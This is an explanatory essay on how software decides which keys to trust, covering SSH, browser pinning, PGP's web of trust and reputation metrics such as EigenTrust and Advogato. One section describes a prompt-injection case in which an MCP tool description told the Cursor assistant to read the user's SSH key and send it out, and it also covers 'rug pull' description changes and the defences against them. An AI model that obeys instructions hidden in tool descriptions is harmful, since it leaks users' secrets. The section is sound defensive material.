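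Server owners can make the first contact safer by publishing their fingerprints in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses. Neef and Wisiol looked up a million popular domain names and got valid answers for 953,147, of which only 105 listed SSH fingerprints. Of those, 28 had fingerprints that matched the server and carried the signatures that stop an attacker from forging the directory's answers. Many of the other domains may have no public SSH server, but the method is clearly rare. It also relies on intermediaries again, because the directory's signatures form a chain in which the operator of .com, for instance, vouches for the keys of example.com.

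### Warnings that people learn to ignore

The second half of the bet is weaker, because host keys change for ordinary reasons. An administrator may reinstall a server or replace it with a new machine of the same name. Suppose Alice sees 20 warnings a year and one in 10,000 comes from an attack. She will meet a real attack about once every 500 years. If each check takes ten minutes, she spends more than three hours a year checking, though she would be right 99.99% of the time if she assumed every warning was a false alarm.

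*Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes a planned test of whether people would notice a false key whose fingerprint resembled the real one. Gutmann first asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how many users had called or e-mailed to verify a changed key in recent years. The staff couldn't remember or find a record of a single case. He dropped the experiment because users who hadn't checked completely different fingerprints were unlikely to notice similar ones. Some users may have checked without contacting support, but the organisations evidently couldn't rely on that.

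Attackers have tools to deceive the few who do look. One tool misreports which version of the SSH protocol the server uses. Alice has no key on file for that version, so she gets the mild first-contact question instead of the alarming warning. Another generates keys until it finds one whose fingerprint looks much like the real one. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues tested six fingerprint formats on 1,047 people and found that the usual strings of hexadecimal digits were more prone to such near-matches than the alternatives.

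### GitHub changes its key

In March 2023 GitHub found that the private half of one of its SSH host keys had briefly appeared in a public repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. People whose computers had stored the old key then saw the full warning, including the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!"

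On a mailing list for developers of the Perl programming language, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had really changed its key, "or am I seeing a genuine man-in-middle attack, or what?" Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. Automated systems could not check the change this way. Johnson (2023), in *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, passed the news to a mailing list at Argonne National Laboratory, where another member replied that the change had caused more than 100 e-mails about failed jobs.

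The warning couldn't answer Mitchell's question, because software that has stored only the old key can't tell GitHub with a new key from an impostor. GitHub published the new fingerprint on its website and offered a command that downloaded the new keys from its web server. Both methods depended on GitHub's web certificate, and therefore on a CA. Anyone who deleted the old key, reconnected and typed "yes" without checking the fingerprint was accepting the new key on trust, as on a first connection.

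The greater danger was that a thief with a copy of the leaked key could impersonate GitHub to anyone who still had the old key on file, and their software would connect without warning. GitHub had no reason to think that anyone had abused the key. But a stored key alerts Alice only when the key changes, and SSH had no equivalent of the browsers' revocation lists to make her computer reject the old one.

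### Pinning keys in the browser

A browser can check on CAs by remembering keys, known as pins. An early example is Chrome's built-in list of Google's keys, which led it to reject DigiNotar's false certificate. Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), a blog post by a CA, also credits these pins with helping to uncover the false certificate that followed TürkTrust's mistake.

Built-in pins avoid the risky first contact because they arrive with the browser. However, Google had to add each site itself, and by 2017 the list covered only Google and a few others, such as Facebook, Dropbox and Yahoo. Three Google engineers, Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, set out a way for any website to create its own pins:

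1. Carol's website sends Alice's browser the fingerprints of one or more keys, with a period for which to remember them.
2. The browser stores them if at least one key is in the site's current certificate chain and at least one is not. The second is a backup, whose private half Carol should keep offline.
3. On later visits the browser checks the chain as usual, then looks for a pinned key in it. If it finds none, it refuses to connect and gives Alice no way to continue.

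Carol can pin her own key or the key of a CA above her. If she pins Intermediate Ltd's key and a backup, a careless CA elsewhere can no longer help Mallory deceive her returning visitors. This gives her much of the protection of name constraints without needing any CA's cooperation. Alice's first visit is still a risk, but a smaller one than in SSH because Mallory needs a certificate that the browser accepts.

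The same strictness could lock out Carol's returning visitors if she loses both her own key and the backup, or pins a CA key that later drops out of her chain. They then can't reach the site until the pins expire, and she can't send them new pins because their browsers refuse the connection. Evans and colleagues suggested a maximum pin lifetime of about 60 days as a compromise between protecting occasional visitors and limiting the damage from mistakes.

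An attacker could cause a lockout on purpose. If Mallory had a false certificate for a site, he could pin his own keys in the browsers of people who hadn't yet stored the real ones. Once he stopped impersonating the site, those browsers would refuse the genuine one. If he broke into Carol's web server, he could obtain a certificate for a key of his own, pin that key for every visitor over several weeks, then remove it and demand money for its return. Security researchers called this RansomPKP, and Carol was exposed to it even if she had never used pinning.

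Palmer (2017), who had helped write the standard, proposed removing it from Chrome two and a half years later in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*. He cited a count that found pins on only 375 of the million most popular websites. Site owners struggled to choose keys that would keep working, because CAs reorganise their chains and devices accept different roots. He knew of no confirmed or rumoured case of hostile pinning. Medley gave users the same reasons in *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67*, and Chrome dropped the feature in version 72. In November 2019, Keeler announced in *intent to unship* that Firefox would do the same.

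Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency instead of pinning. Several people in the discussion objected that a log helps a site's owner find a false certificate after a CA has issued it, while a pin blocks it immediately. They also objected that nobody monitors the logs for small sites. One Chromium developer was uneasy that the built-in pins would outlast the pins that any site could set. Sleevi answered a related objection by arguing that browser and operating system makers should choose the CAs, and that letting each website choose makes users less safe. Few sites had tried pinning, so there is little evidence on how often it would have stopped an attack.

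### Messaging apps and key transparency

Encrypted messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal also store a contact's key and can notify the user when it changes. The company behind the app runs the server that hands out the keys, so it could substitute its own key, as Mallory did in the café. Users can rule this out by comparing a code in person or scanning one from the other's screen. But a contact's key can also change when they replace their phone or reinstall the app, so most notifications are false alarms.

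Key transparency adds a public log. The company puts every user's current key into a Merkle tree like the ones that hold website certificates. Alice's app asks for proof that the key it received for Carol is in the tree, and Carol's phone checks that the tree lists only her keys under her name. If the company gives Alice a false key, it has to enter that key where Carol's phone can find it or show the two of them different trees. Outside auditors make showing different trees riskier by checking and recording each version. WhatsApp announced such a system in 2023, and Apple added one to iMessage the same year. Cloudflare has since audited WhatsApp's.

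With the log, Carol's phone checks whether a key change is legitimate, because Alice can't tell. The log still only links keys to accounts, so if Mallory opens an account in Carol's name, the tree will correctly list his key for it, and Alice has to find out some other way that the account isn't Carol's.

### Remembering what an AI tool said it did

AI assistants face a similar problem with the tools they use. Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server offers tools and describes each one in text that the AI model reads. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the danger with a tool that was described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private SSH key and pass it along in an extra field. The coding assistant Cursor followed them, and its approval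 window didn't show the user the full contents of the call.

A server can also change a harmless description after the user approves it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later uploads financial documents under the same name and version number. Invariant Labs recommended the SSH remedy of storing a hash of the description at approval and checking the description against it before each use.

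Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that does this. It sits between the assistant and the server and blocks every tool until the user has reviewed the server's instructions and tool descriptions. If a tool's description or list of inputs changes, the program blocks that tool and keeps the new text from the model until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. Trail of Bits warned that frequent updates would wear users down, and advised organisations to have security engineers review the updates centrally.

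*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the public MCP registry and found that 40.6% of servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. The registry doesn't record versions of tool descriptions, so outsiders can't use it to see when those descriptions change. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that the TypeScript and Python software kits for MCP passed on changed definitions silently. Storing the whole definition would have caught the changes it studied, but it would also have triggered 2,004 new approval requests, 807 of them for changes to a description or title alone.

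Storing only the list of inputs would skip those 807 and cut the requests to 1,197, but it would miss an attack like the one on Cursor if the attacker edited just the description. The version of Invariant Labs' scanner that *SchemaCaps* tested stored only the description, so it gave no warning when a server widened a tool's inputs.

A complete record of the description does not cover the program behind it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that one server, fixed to a single release, ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks because its launcher fetched fresh copies from a public collection. The security company Corelight, where this happened, then froze five servers completely and found no change across 457 starts over two weeks. But frozen software misses security fixes, and on one server 40 packages were already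 older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

### Who vouches for the first key

When Alice reconnects to a server over SSH, her software checks the server's key only against the one it saved earlier, so a careless CA such as Fina can't mislead her. A match means that she has reached someone who holds the same key as last time. If that was Mallory, the keys will keep matching, and she will see no warning, for as long as he intercepts her connections.

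The file gives her no reason to accept the first key. The reason has to come from an administrator on the phone, a web certificate, the maker of her browser or an engineer who has read the tool's description, and she depends on the care and honesty of whoever supplies it, just as she would in a chain. Because she remembers the answer, she depends on them once instead of on every visit, until the key changes and she has to ask again.

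## PGP: a valid key is not a trustworthy introducer

When Alice first receives Carol's key, she can ask people she already knows whether it is genuine. The programmer Phil Zimmermann built this idea into PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an e-mail encryption program he released in 1991. Any user can sign anyone else's key, and each user decides whose signatures to accept as evidence instead of relying on a root store. A person whose signatures Alice accepts is called an introducer, and the network of signatures is called the web of trust. GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, still works this way by default.

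### Two judgments about every key

In PGP, Alice judges two things separately. Key validity is the conclusion that a key belongs to the person it names. Owner trust is her rating of that person as an introducer, based on how carefully they check keys before signing them.

A key can be valid without its owner being a trustworthy introducer, and vice versa. Carol may have given Alice her key in person, which makes it valid, but still sign any key she is emailed. Or Alice may know that Grace is careful about which keys she signs but have no proof that the key with Grace's name on it belongs to Grace. Alice then can't rely on signatures made with that key, because Mallory may have made them.

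*Validating a PGP key without personal contact* compares a valid key to a website's certificate. In this comparison, a key acts like a CA only if it is both valid and trusted. Alice decides for herself which PGP keys to trust, whereas on the web the issuer decides which of its customers become CAs by setting a flag in the certificate.

GnuPG's handbook gives four levels of owner trust. "Unknown" is the starting level for everyone else's keys, and "none" is for people who sign carelessly. "Marginal" is for people who understand what signing a key means and check keys properly before signing them. "Full" is for people whose signature on a key Alice considers as good as her own. Owner trust is referral trust only for checking who owns a key, so Alice can give Carol full owner trust and still refuse to lend her money.

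### How GnuPG works out which keys are valid

With GnuPG's standard settings, a key has to pass two tests. The first is about signatures, and any one of these is enough:

- Alice has signed the key herself.
- One fully trusted introducer, whose own key is valid, has signed it.
- Three marginally trusted introducers, whose own keys are valid, have signed it.

The second test is that the path of signatures from Alice to the key has no more than five steps.

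Suppose Alice has checked the keys of Bob, Dave and Erin in person and signed them. She trusts Bob fully as an introducer, and Dave and Erin marginally. She also trusts Grace fully, because she knows Grace is careful, but she hasn't checked Grace's key. She has no opinion of Carol or Heidi.

| Key owner | Who signed the key | Alice's owner trust | Valid for Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice | full | yes |
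| Dave | Alice | marginal | yes |
| Erin | Alice | marginal | yes |
| Carol | Bob | unknown | yes |
| Grace | Carol, Dave, Erin | full | no, one marginal signature short |
| Heidi | Grace | unknown | no |

Bob's signature is enough to make Carol's key valid, so Alice can write to her safely. But Alice hasn't rated Carol, so Carol's signature on Grace's key doesn't count. GnuPG counts only the other two signatures on Grace's key, and it needs three. Alice has a high opinion of Grace, but Heidi's key still isn't valid because its only signature comes from a key that may not be Grace's.

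Now suppose Alice gets to know Carol and changes Carol's rating to marginal. Nobody has signed anything new, but Grace's key now has its third marginal signature and becomes valid. Because Alice trusts Grace fully, Heidi's key becomes valid as well.

The limit of five steps is abrupt. If each person in a chain has signed the next person's key and Alice trusts all of them fully, GnuPG treats the fifth key as just as valid as the first and rejects the sixth. In Jøsang's arithmetic, by contrast, Alice's belief falls a little with every link. According to the manual, cautious users can change the numbers, but requiring more signatures or shorter paths means that Alice has to check more keys in person.

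### Why owner trust doesn't pass along

When Bob signs Carol's key, he states publicly that it is hers. His rating of her as an introducer stays in a file on his own computer. Even if he rates her highly, Alice's copy of GnuPG does not have his rating and ignores Carol's signatures until Alice rates Carol herself.

This prevents much of what Christianson called promiscuous transitivity, because Bob can't add an introducer to Alice's list. It also limits how far the web can reach. To accept a key five steps away, Alice needs an opinion of the four people in between, and she may never have met most of them. If she rates them highly only because Bob recommends them, she reintroduces the dependence on his judgment that the software avoids.

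She also has little evidence to base a rating on. Frank Eigler pointed out in *kernel.org status* (2011), an e-mail discussion among Linux developers, that a signature gives "no proof how rigorously they investigated the person." In his view the reliable part of the web was "only one hop deep."

GnuPG lets signers record how carefully they checked a key, but its *How to change the configuration* describes defaults that make this of little use. Level 1 means the signer didn't verify the key at all, and level 3 might mean a meeting in person, a passport check and a test of the e-mail address. By default, GnuPG records level 0, which makes no claim. When it works out which keys are valid, it ignores level 1 signatures by default but accepts level 0, so a signature from someone who admits to not checking counts for less than one from someone who makes no claim.

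Requiring three marginal signatures helps only if the signers are independent. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, suggested giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring more signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive several people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP expert, replied that one person can hold many keys and sign with all of them. Three different people can also make the same mistake if they all checked the same forged passport.

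### Trust signatures

OpenPGP, the technical standard that grew out of PGP, added trust signatures for users who do want to pass on introducer status. A trust signature combines an ordinary statement that a key is genuine with a rating (marginal or full), a level and, optionally, a scope.

The level determines what the key's owner may do on Alice's behalf:

1. If Alice gives Bob a level 1 trust signature, Bob becomes an introducer for her.
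2. If she gives him level 2, he can also appoint introducers. Suppose he then makes a level 1 trust signature on Carol's key. Alice's software accepts Carol as an introducer, though Alice has never rated her.
3. Each appointment uses up a level, so Carol can't appoint anyone else. Bob can't get round this by writing a higher number in his signature on Carol's key.

The level works like the path-length limit in a CA's certificate, and the scope works like a name constraint. For instance, Alice can limit Bob to keys with e-mail addresses at example.com. A company could set up an internal CA this way. Each employee would make one level 1 trust signature on the company's signing key, limited to the company's domain, and would then accept every colleague's key that the company key had signed.

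Linux Foundation's *PGP web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* illustrates a wider grant of trust with characters from *The Three Musketeers*. D'Artagnan makes a single trust signature on the King's key, with full trust and a depth of 2, and then accepts the keys of nearly everyone at the French court. Unlike Christianson's Alice, he agreed to this in advance, but he still doesn't know whom the King will appoint. Hardly anyone outside a few organisations uses trust signatures.

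### How much of the web people used

PGP users found each other's keys and signatures through keyservers, public directories that exchange their contents. Researchers measured the web of trust by its "strong set," the largest group of keys in which a path of signatures leads from every key to every other. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues found that about 45,000 of the roughly 2.7 million keys in keyserver data from December 2009 were in the strong set. Many of the other keys were old or abandoned, so the share among active users was higher than this 2%. But a path of signatures is useful to Alice only if she trusts the introducers along it, and outsiders cannot measure that because owner trust is private.

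Some of the signatures were also poor evidence of who owned a key. People who wanted to join the strong set went to key-signing parties, where they showed each other identity documents and the fingerprints of their keys. The Linux developer Jon Masters stopped going because he found the parties "mostly a show." Another developer in *kernel.org status* described people who checked a fingerprint against a keyserver's copy of the key, downloaded the key later and signed it without checking again. An attacker would only need to replace the key between the check and the download.

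Ordinary users had trouble with PGP long before they got to rating introducers. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an e-mail with PGP 5.0. Four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. The experiment tested the program as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people could have learned to rate introducers. According to GnuPG's own wiki, most people don't want to maintain such ratings, and without them GnuPG will verify only the keys they have signed themselves. The manual says that even security-conscious users rarely keep their ratings up to date, and mostly accept a key on first use as SSH users do. It calls its evidence for this anecdotal, but the developers had no obvious reason to criticize their own design.

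### The flood of 2019

The keyservers let anyone add a signature to any key without the owner's consent, and they never deleted signatures.

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers added large numbers of junk signatures to the keys of Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's FAQ. Hansen warned that anyone who imported one of these keys would probably break their copy of GnuPG in hard-to-diagnose ways. Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019) quotes Gillmor's complaint that his identity had been "spammed to the point where it is unusable in standard workflows."

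The attackers didn't need to deceive anyone about who owned a key. GnuPG would have given their signatures no weight, because nobody had rated the signers, but it still had to read them all.

Filtering out the junk was difficult because the keyservers copied each other's data. In the e-mail discussion *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Gallagher (2019) pointed out that every server would have to block the same uploads, since any server that accepted them would spread them to the rest. Hansen was most worried about people without technical skills. Many Linux systems use OpenPGP signatures to check the software they download, and the technology publisher Packt described this as the standard's main use by then. An attacker who made a widely used signing key unusable could therefore have blocked updates on many computers.

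GnuPG's developers responded by changing what the program imports. When it fetches a key from an ordinary keyserver, it now keeps only the signatures that the owner made with that key. A newer keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, removes other people's signatures before it hands out a key. These changes stop the flooding, but they also discard the genuine signatures that formed the web of trust. If Alice downloads Carol's key with the default settings, she doesn't get Bob's signature on it.

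GnuPG now looks up missing keys through Web Key Directory, in which the owner of an e-mail domain publishes its users' keys on a web server. Alice's software fetches the key for carol@example.com from example.com. This takes no effort from Alice, but she depends on whoever runs that domain and on the CA that certified its web server, much as she does when she visits a website.

### Why Debian and the Linux kernel kept it

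In December 2025 Peter Gutmann, who had looked for SSH users who checked changed keys and found none, asked on a security mailing list whether anything actually used the "cobweb of trust." Henrik Ahlgren suggested Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers, whose developers still hold key-signing parties. Debian accepts software packages only if the uploader's key is in its official collection of keys. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, gave the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as another example.

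Linux kernel developers began organising their web of trust after intruders broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the code, in 2011. According to the *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* in the kernel's documentation, the site's administrators have since assumed that attackers could compromise any part of their infrastructure at any time. They want people to trust the developers who sign the code, not the servers that store it. Web Key Directory would be a poor fit because it would make a server the source of the keys.

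The developers disagreed at first about how strict to be. H. Peter Anvin offered to sign a colleague's key over the phone. Adrian Bunk (2011) objected that signing without seeing a passport was a common mistake, however long the two people had known each other. Anvin could probably recognise a colleague's voice, and the project's maintainers need to know that a key belongs to the person whose code they have accepted for years, which a passport doesn't show. But Bunk also had a point, because people further along the chain can't tell from the signature which kind of check Anvin made.

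According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a new kernel developer needs signatures from two others. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation maintains the collection of keys, and its change log, *Kernel developers PGP keys*, shows him adding new developers' keys and updating old ones. The project began distributing this collection only after the flood of 2019, and *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git* lists the public keyservers' vulnerability to such attacks among the reasons. The flood probably did the developers little harm. Ryabitsev doubted at the time that any kernel developer refreshed keys from the public servers, and Hansen described the group as close-knit and able to look after itself.

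Kernel developers can make a web of trust work because they work together for years and meet at conferences, which gives them some basis for judging one another, and because they need to recognise a limited number of people. Ryabitsev also does much of the record-keeping for everyone, which makes him something like an authority, although anyone with the collection can check the signatures in it. A member of the public who wants to send one private e-mail to a stranger has none of these advantages.

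Even the kernel's web of trust needs upkeep, because many of its oldest signatures used SHA-1, a hash function that GnuPG no longer considers secure. When GnuPG stops accepting them, developers who were well connected can lose their paths to one another. In *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, Kleine-König drew attention to the problem and invited developers to a key-signing session at a conference in Nice.

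In 2023, GnuPG's developers also left the standard it shared with other OpenPGP programs and adopted their own specification. Support for the last GnuPG version that followed the shared standard was due to end in mid-2026. Tux Machines' *LWN on Kernel, Fedora and GPG 2.5, and postmarketOS* (2026) reports that Fedora, another version of Linux, was debating what to offer its users instead.

### Proposals to replace the kernel's web

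LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation, wants to replace the kernel's PGP signatures with digital credentials. It objects that the present system lets everyone see who has signed whose key, which some people would rather keep private, and that signing by hand takes too much work for the tens of thousands of other open-source projects. Under its plan, developers would exchange signed "relationship credentials" through software on their own devices. A project could also issue a credential showing that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential, without revealing who that person is.

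Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised that their talk *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, scheduled for 7 October at the Linux Plumbers Conference in Prague, would demonstrate that the system was ready for kernel.org. All three speakers come from organisations that are building or promoting it.

Supporters of the plan cite the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool. Someone using an invented identity contributed to the project for two years, became a maintainer and planted malicious code. Proof that each contributor is one real person would make it harder to run several invented identities at once, but the attacker could have obtained a credential too. Other maintainers could have sincerely vouched for the attacker after seeing two years of useful work.

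## Computing trust across a network, and the problem of false identities

GnuPG expects Alice to rate every introducer herself, and few people do. A trust metric is an algorithm that does this work for her, using who vouches for whom to compute how far to trust a stranger. Designers have proposed trust metrics for file-sharing networks, websites and AI agents. All of these metrics have to cope with the fact that one person can open many accounts.

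*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004), a draft of a doctoral thesis, describes the simplest way to compute trust across a network. The algorithm starts from a "seed", an account that Alice already trusts, and accepts every account it can reach by following statements of trust. If Mallory persuades anyone whose account is accepted to vouch for one of his, he can use it to vouch for a million others, and the algorithm accepts them all.

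Limiting the length of the chain does little to stop false identities. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, points out that an attacker only has to deceive someone at least two steps inside the limit. If the limit is five steps, an attacker who deceives someone three steps from the seed gets a first account at step four and can add any number of others at step five.

### EigenTrust

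In 2003 three Stanford researchers proposed a better metric for peer-to-peer networks, in which people download files directly from one another's computers. Some of those computers served decoys or viruses. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gave each computer, or peer, a single score that reflects everyone's experience of it:

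1. Bob takes the number of good files he has received from each peer and subtracts the number of bad ones. He replaces any negative result with zero.
2. He divides each result by their total, so that his ratings add up to 1. Without this step, Mallory could award his friends a million points each.
3. The algorithm weights each peer's ratings by that peer's own score, adds them up to get new scores, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

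The formula for a peer's new score is:

new score = (1 − a) × (sum of each rater's score × the rating it gave) + a × p

Here p is the peer's share of a fixed allowance for "pre-trusted" peers, such as the network's designers, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of that allowance.

Suppose a network has four peers: Alice, Bob, and two accounts that Mallory runs. Alice has received good files only from Bob, so she rates him 1. Bob's results are 8 for Alice and 2 for Mallory's first account, which sent him a few good files, so he rates them 0.8 and 0.2. Mallory's accounts rate each other 1. Alice is the only pre-trusted peer, and a is 0.2.

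| Round | Alice | Bob | Mallory's first account | Mallory's second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Final | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

In round 2, for example, Mallory's first account receives (1 − a) × Bob's score × Bob's rating of that account, or 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Alice receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 from Bob plus her allowance of 0.2, for a total of 0.712.

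Mallory's accounts end up with a combined 26% of the trust. Bob's mistake sends them only about 5% in each round, but they pass it back and forth, which multiplies it by five. The multiplier is 1/a, so a larger allowance would reduce it, but the scores would then be less informative about anyone the designers had not chosen in advance.

Without pre-trusted peers, Mallory would end up with all the trust. If a is 0 and all four start with 0.25, Alice and Bob lose a fifth of their combined trust every two rounds, because Bob passes some to Mallory and Mallory never passes any back. After 20 rounds they have about 5% between them, and Mallory gradually gets that too. He also gets all the trust if the designers choose him as the pre-trusted peer by mistake, since his accounts then start with all of it and keep it. Kamvar and his co-authors call the pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing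 very few of them.

In simulations, EigenTrust worked well against peers that simply lied. When 40% of the peers colluded to lie, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest users' mistakes caused roughly half of that 10%. When colluders sent good files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake even with EigenTrust.

In the most efficient attack, some of Mallory's peers acted as spies. They sent only good files, earned high scores and gave all their ratings to others in the group that sent only fakes. With about 500 good uploads, the group spread around 5,000 fake files, twice as many as colluders who mixed good and fake files themselves. The spies exploited EigenTrust's assumption that a peer that supplies good files will also rate others honestly. In Jøsang's terms, EigenTrust treats functional trust as referral trust.

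Newcomers are another weak point. A new peer starts with a score of zero and would otherwise never get a chance to improve it, so the system sends 10% of downloads to peers with that score. Mallory can fill this group with thousands of new accounts, send one fake file from each and then abandon the account. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that hardly anyone picks them. Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring some effort to create each account, for example by asking the user to read distorted text, but computers can now read such text too.

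### Why false identities are hard to exclude

Mallory's thousands of accounts are an example of a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, defined this as one party forging multiple identities. It distinguished entities, the people or machines that exist, from identities, the names they use on the network. Many systems store a file on several computers, or ask several computers the same question, in case one is faulty or hostile. That precaution fails if the computers' identities all belong to one entity.

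Douceur asked what Alice's computer can do if no central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity. The computer can either test identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others.

Alice could test identities by giving each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve. If an entity has 50 times the power of the weakest computer she wants to admit, it can solve 50 puzzles in the same time and pass as 50 identities. She also has to test all the identities at once, or Mallory can solve a puzzle for one and then reuse the same machine for the next, as many times as he likes.

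Vouching makes the problem worse. Suppose Alice accepts any identity that three accepted identities vouch for. Mallory can get three identities accepted with a computer four times as powerful as the weakest participant's, and those three can then vouch for any number of others. Even with an ordinary computer, he can get 1,000 identities vouched for if 3,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, because he can present a different identity to each group of three.

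Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources and test one another simultaneously. He considered both conditions unrealistic for a large network. His argument applies to strangers who know one another only through messages, and not to Linux kernel developers who meet at conferences, because one person cannot pose as several people there.

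Some systems implicitly depend on a central authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses, for instance, relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warned that a change in the allocation rules could accidentally remove the network's protection against false identities. Web certificates alone don't solve the problem either, because anyone can buy a hundred domain names.

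### How one mistake can count ten times

A trust metric can make Sybil attacks easier if it treats each chain of vouchers as separate evidence. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents from different organisations can identify themselves, pass on limited permissions and pay one another. An agent can publish a signed statement that another agent has a particular ability, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Other agents use these statements to choose between, for example, two weather services.

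The system works out a score for each path of up to four links. It multiplies the confidences along the path and then halves the result once for every link. To combine the paths it uses a formula called noisy-OR:

trust = 1 − (1 − score of path 1) × (1 − score of path 2) × …

A path of three links with confidence 0.9 each scores 0.5³ × 0.9³ = 0.09, compared with 0.73 under Jøsang's discount. An attacker therefore seems to gain little from a long chain.

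Suppose, though, that Alice's agent makes one mistake and vouches for an account that Mallory controls. That account vouches for ten more that he has invented, and all ten vouch for a twelfth. Ten paths of three links now lead from Alice's agent to the twelfth account, and each scores about 0.09. The formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰, or about 0.62 if the path score is not rounded first.

All ten paths begin with the same link, from Alice's agent to Mallory's first account. The system gives that account a score of 0.45, but gives a higher score to the twelfth account, whose whole reputation depends on the first. Counting the shared link once would lower the twelfth account's score to 0.40. Even that is too high, because the ten accounts in the middle belong to one person, so the ten paths are no better evidence than a single path, which scores 0.09.

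Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared links make the score too high. They calculate that the error is at most 1/16 when two paths, each two links long, share one link. In the example here, ten longer paths share a link and the error is about 0.21, more than three times as large. They did not measure the error in realistic networks, and leave that to future work.

Their main defence is to charge at least 1,000 satoshis for each identity (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). In their tests, a ring of 20 false identities, which would cost about 20,000 satoshis, reached a score of 0.998. But five identities already reached 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis, or $5 if a bitcoin cost $100,000. They therefore say that the system deters Sybil attacks but isn't formally resistant to them. A $5 fee would do little to protect an agent that hands over valuable work to anything that scores above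 0.4.

### Advogato and the limit on each member

Levien thought people were wrong to conclude from weak trust metrics that a central identity service was necessary. He conceded that an algorithm cannot keep out every false account, but it can limit how many get in.

He began with metrics that judge each account separately, and found that none of them can offer much protection. Suppose a legitimate account gets in because three members vouch for it. If Mallory takes over those three members, he can have them vouch for his own account in the same way, and the algorithm cannot tell the two accounts apart. Mallory can repeat this for as many accounts as he wants.

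Levien's alternative evaluates all the accounts together and gives them a limited supply of trust to share. The method builds on Levien and Aiken's *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (1998) and treats trust like water flowing through pipes. He used it on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the algorithm determined who could post articles.

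The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives each member a capacity, which is smaller the further the member is from the seed. Advogato gave the seed 800, members one or two steps away 200, and members three steps away 50.
2. Trust flows from the seed along the certificates. No member can receive more than their capacity.
3. Each member who receives any trust uses one unit to be accepted and can pass on the rest.
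4. The algorithm finds the arrangement that accepts the most members.

Suppose Bob has a capacity of 3 and Mallory tricks him into certifying an account. Bob's own acceptance uses one unit, which leaves two. Each of Mallory's accounts also needs one unit to be accepted, and every unit that reaches them has to come through Bob. Mallory can therefore get at most two accounts accepted, no matter how many he creates or how they certify one another.

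By the same reasoning, however many members are deceived, the total number of false accounts is at most the sum of those members' capacities, minus one for each member. If Mallory deceives two members with a capacity of 3 each and one with a capacity of 50, he can get in at most 2 + 2 + 49 = 53 false accounts.

This protection can also exclude honest newcomers. If Bob has certified two of them, they compete with Mallory's accounts for the same two units. A new certificate can therefore push somebody else out, which cannot happen in the simplest metric. Levien showed that a metric has to allow this to resist attack well. Adding a certificate still never reduces the total number of accepted members.

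Ruderman found a gap in the proof. The limit depends on the deceived members' capacities after the attack, and Mallory can raise those capacities by bringing the members closer to the seed. In Ruderman's example, Mallory deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each. If deceiving a member takes effort equal to that member's capacity, the attack takes 800 units of effort, and the proof seems to limit Mallory to 399 accounts. But if the high-capacity member certifies one of Mallory's accounts, and that account certifies the 400 distant members, they are then two steps from the high-capacity member and each has a capacity of 25. The limit rises to 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999 accounts.

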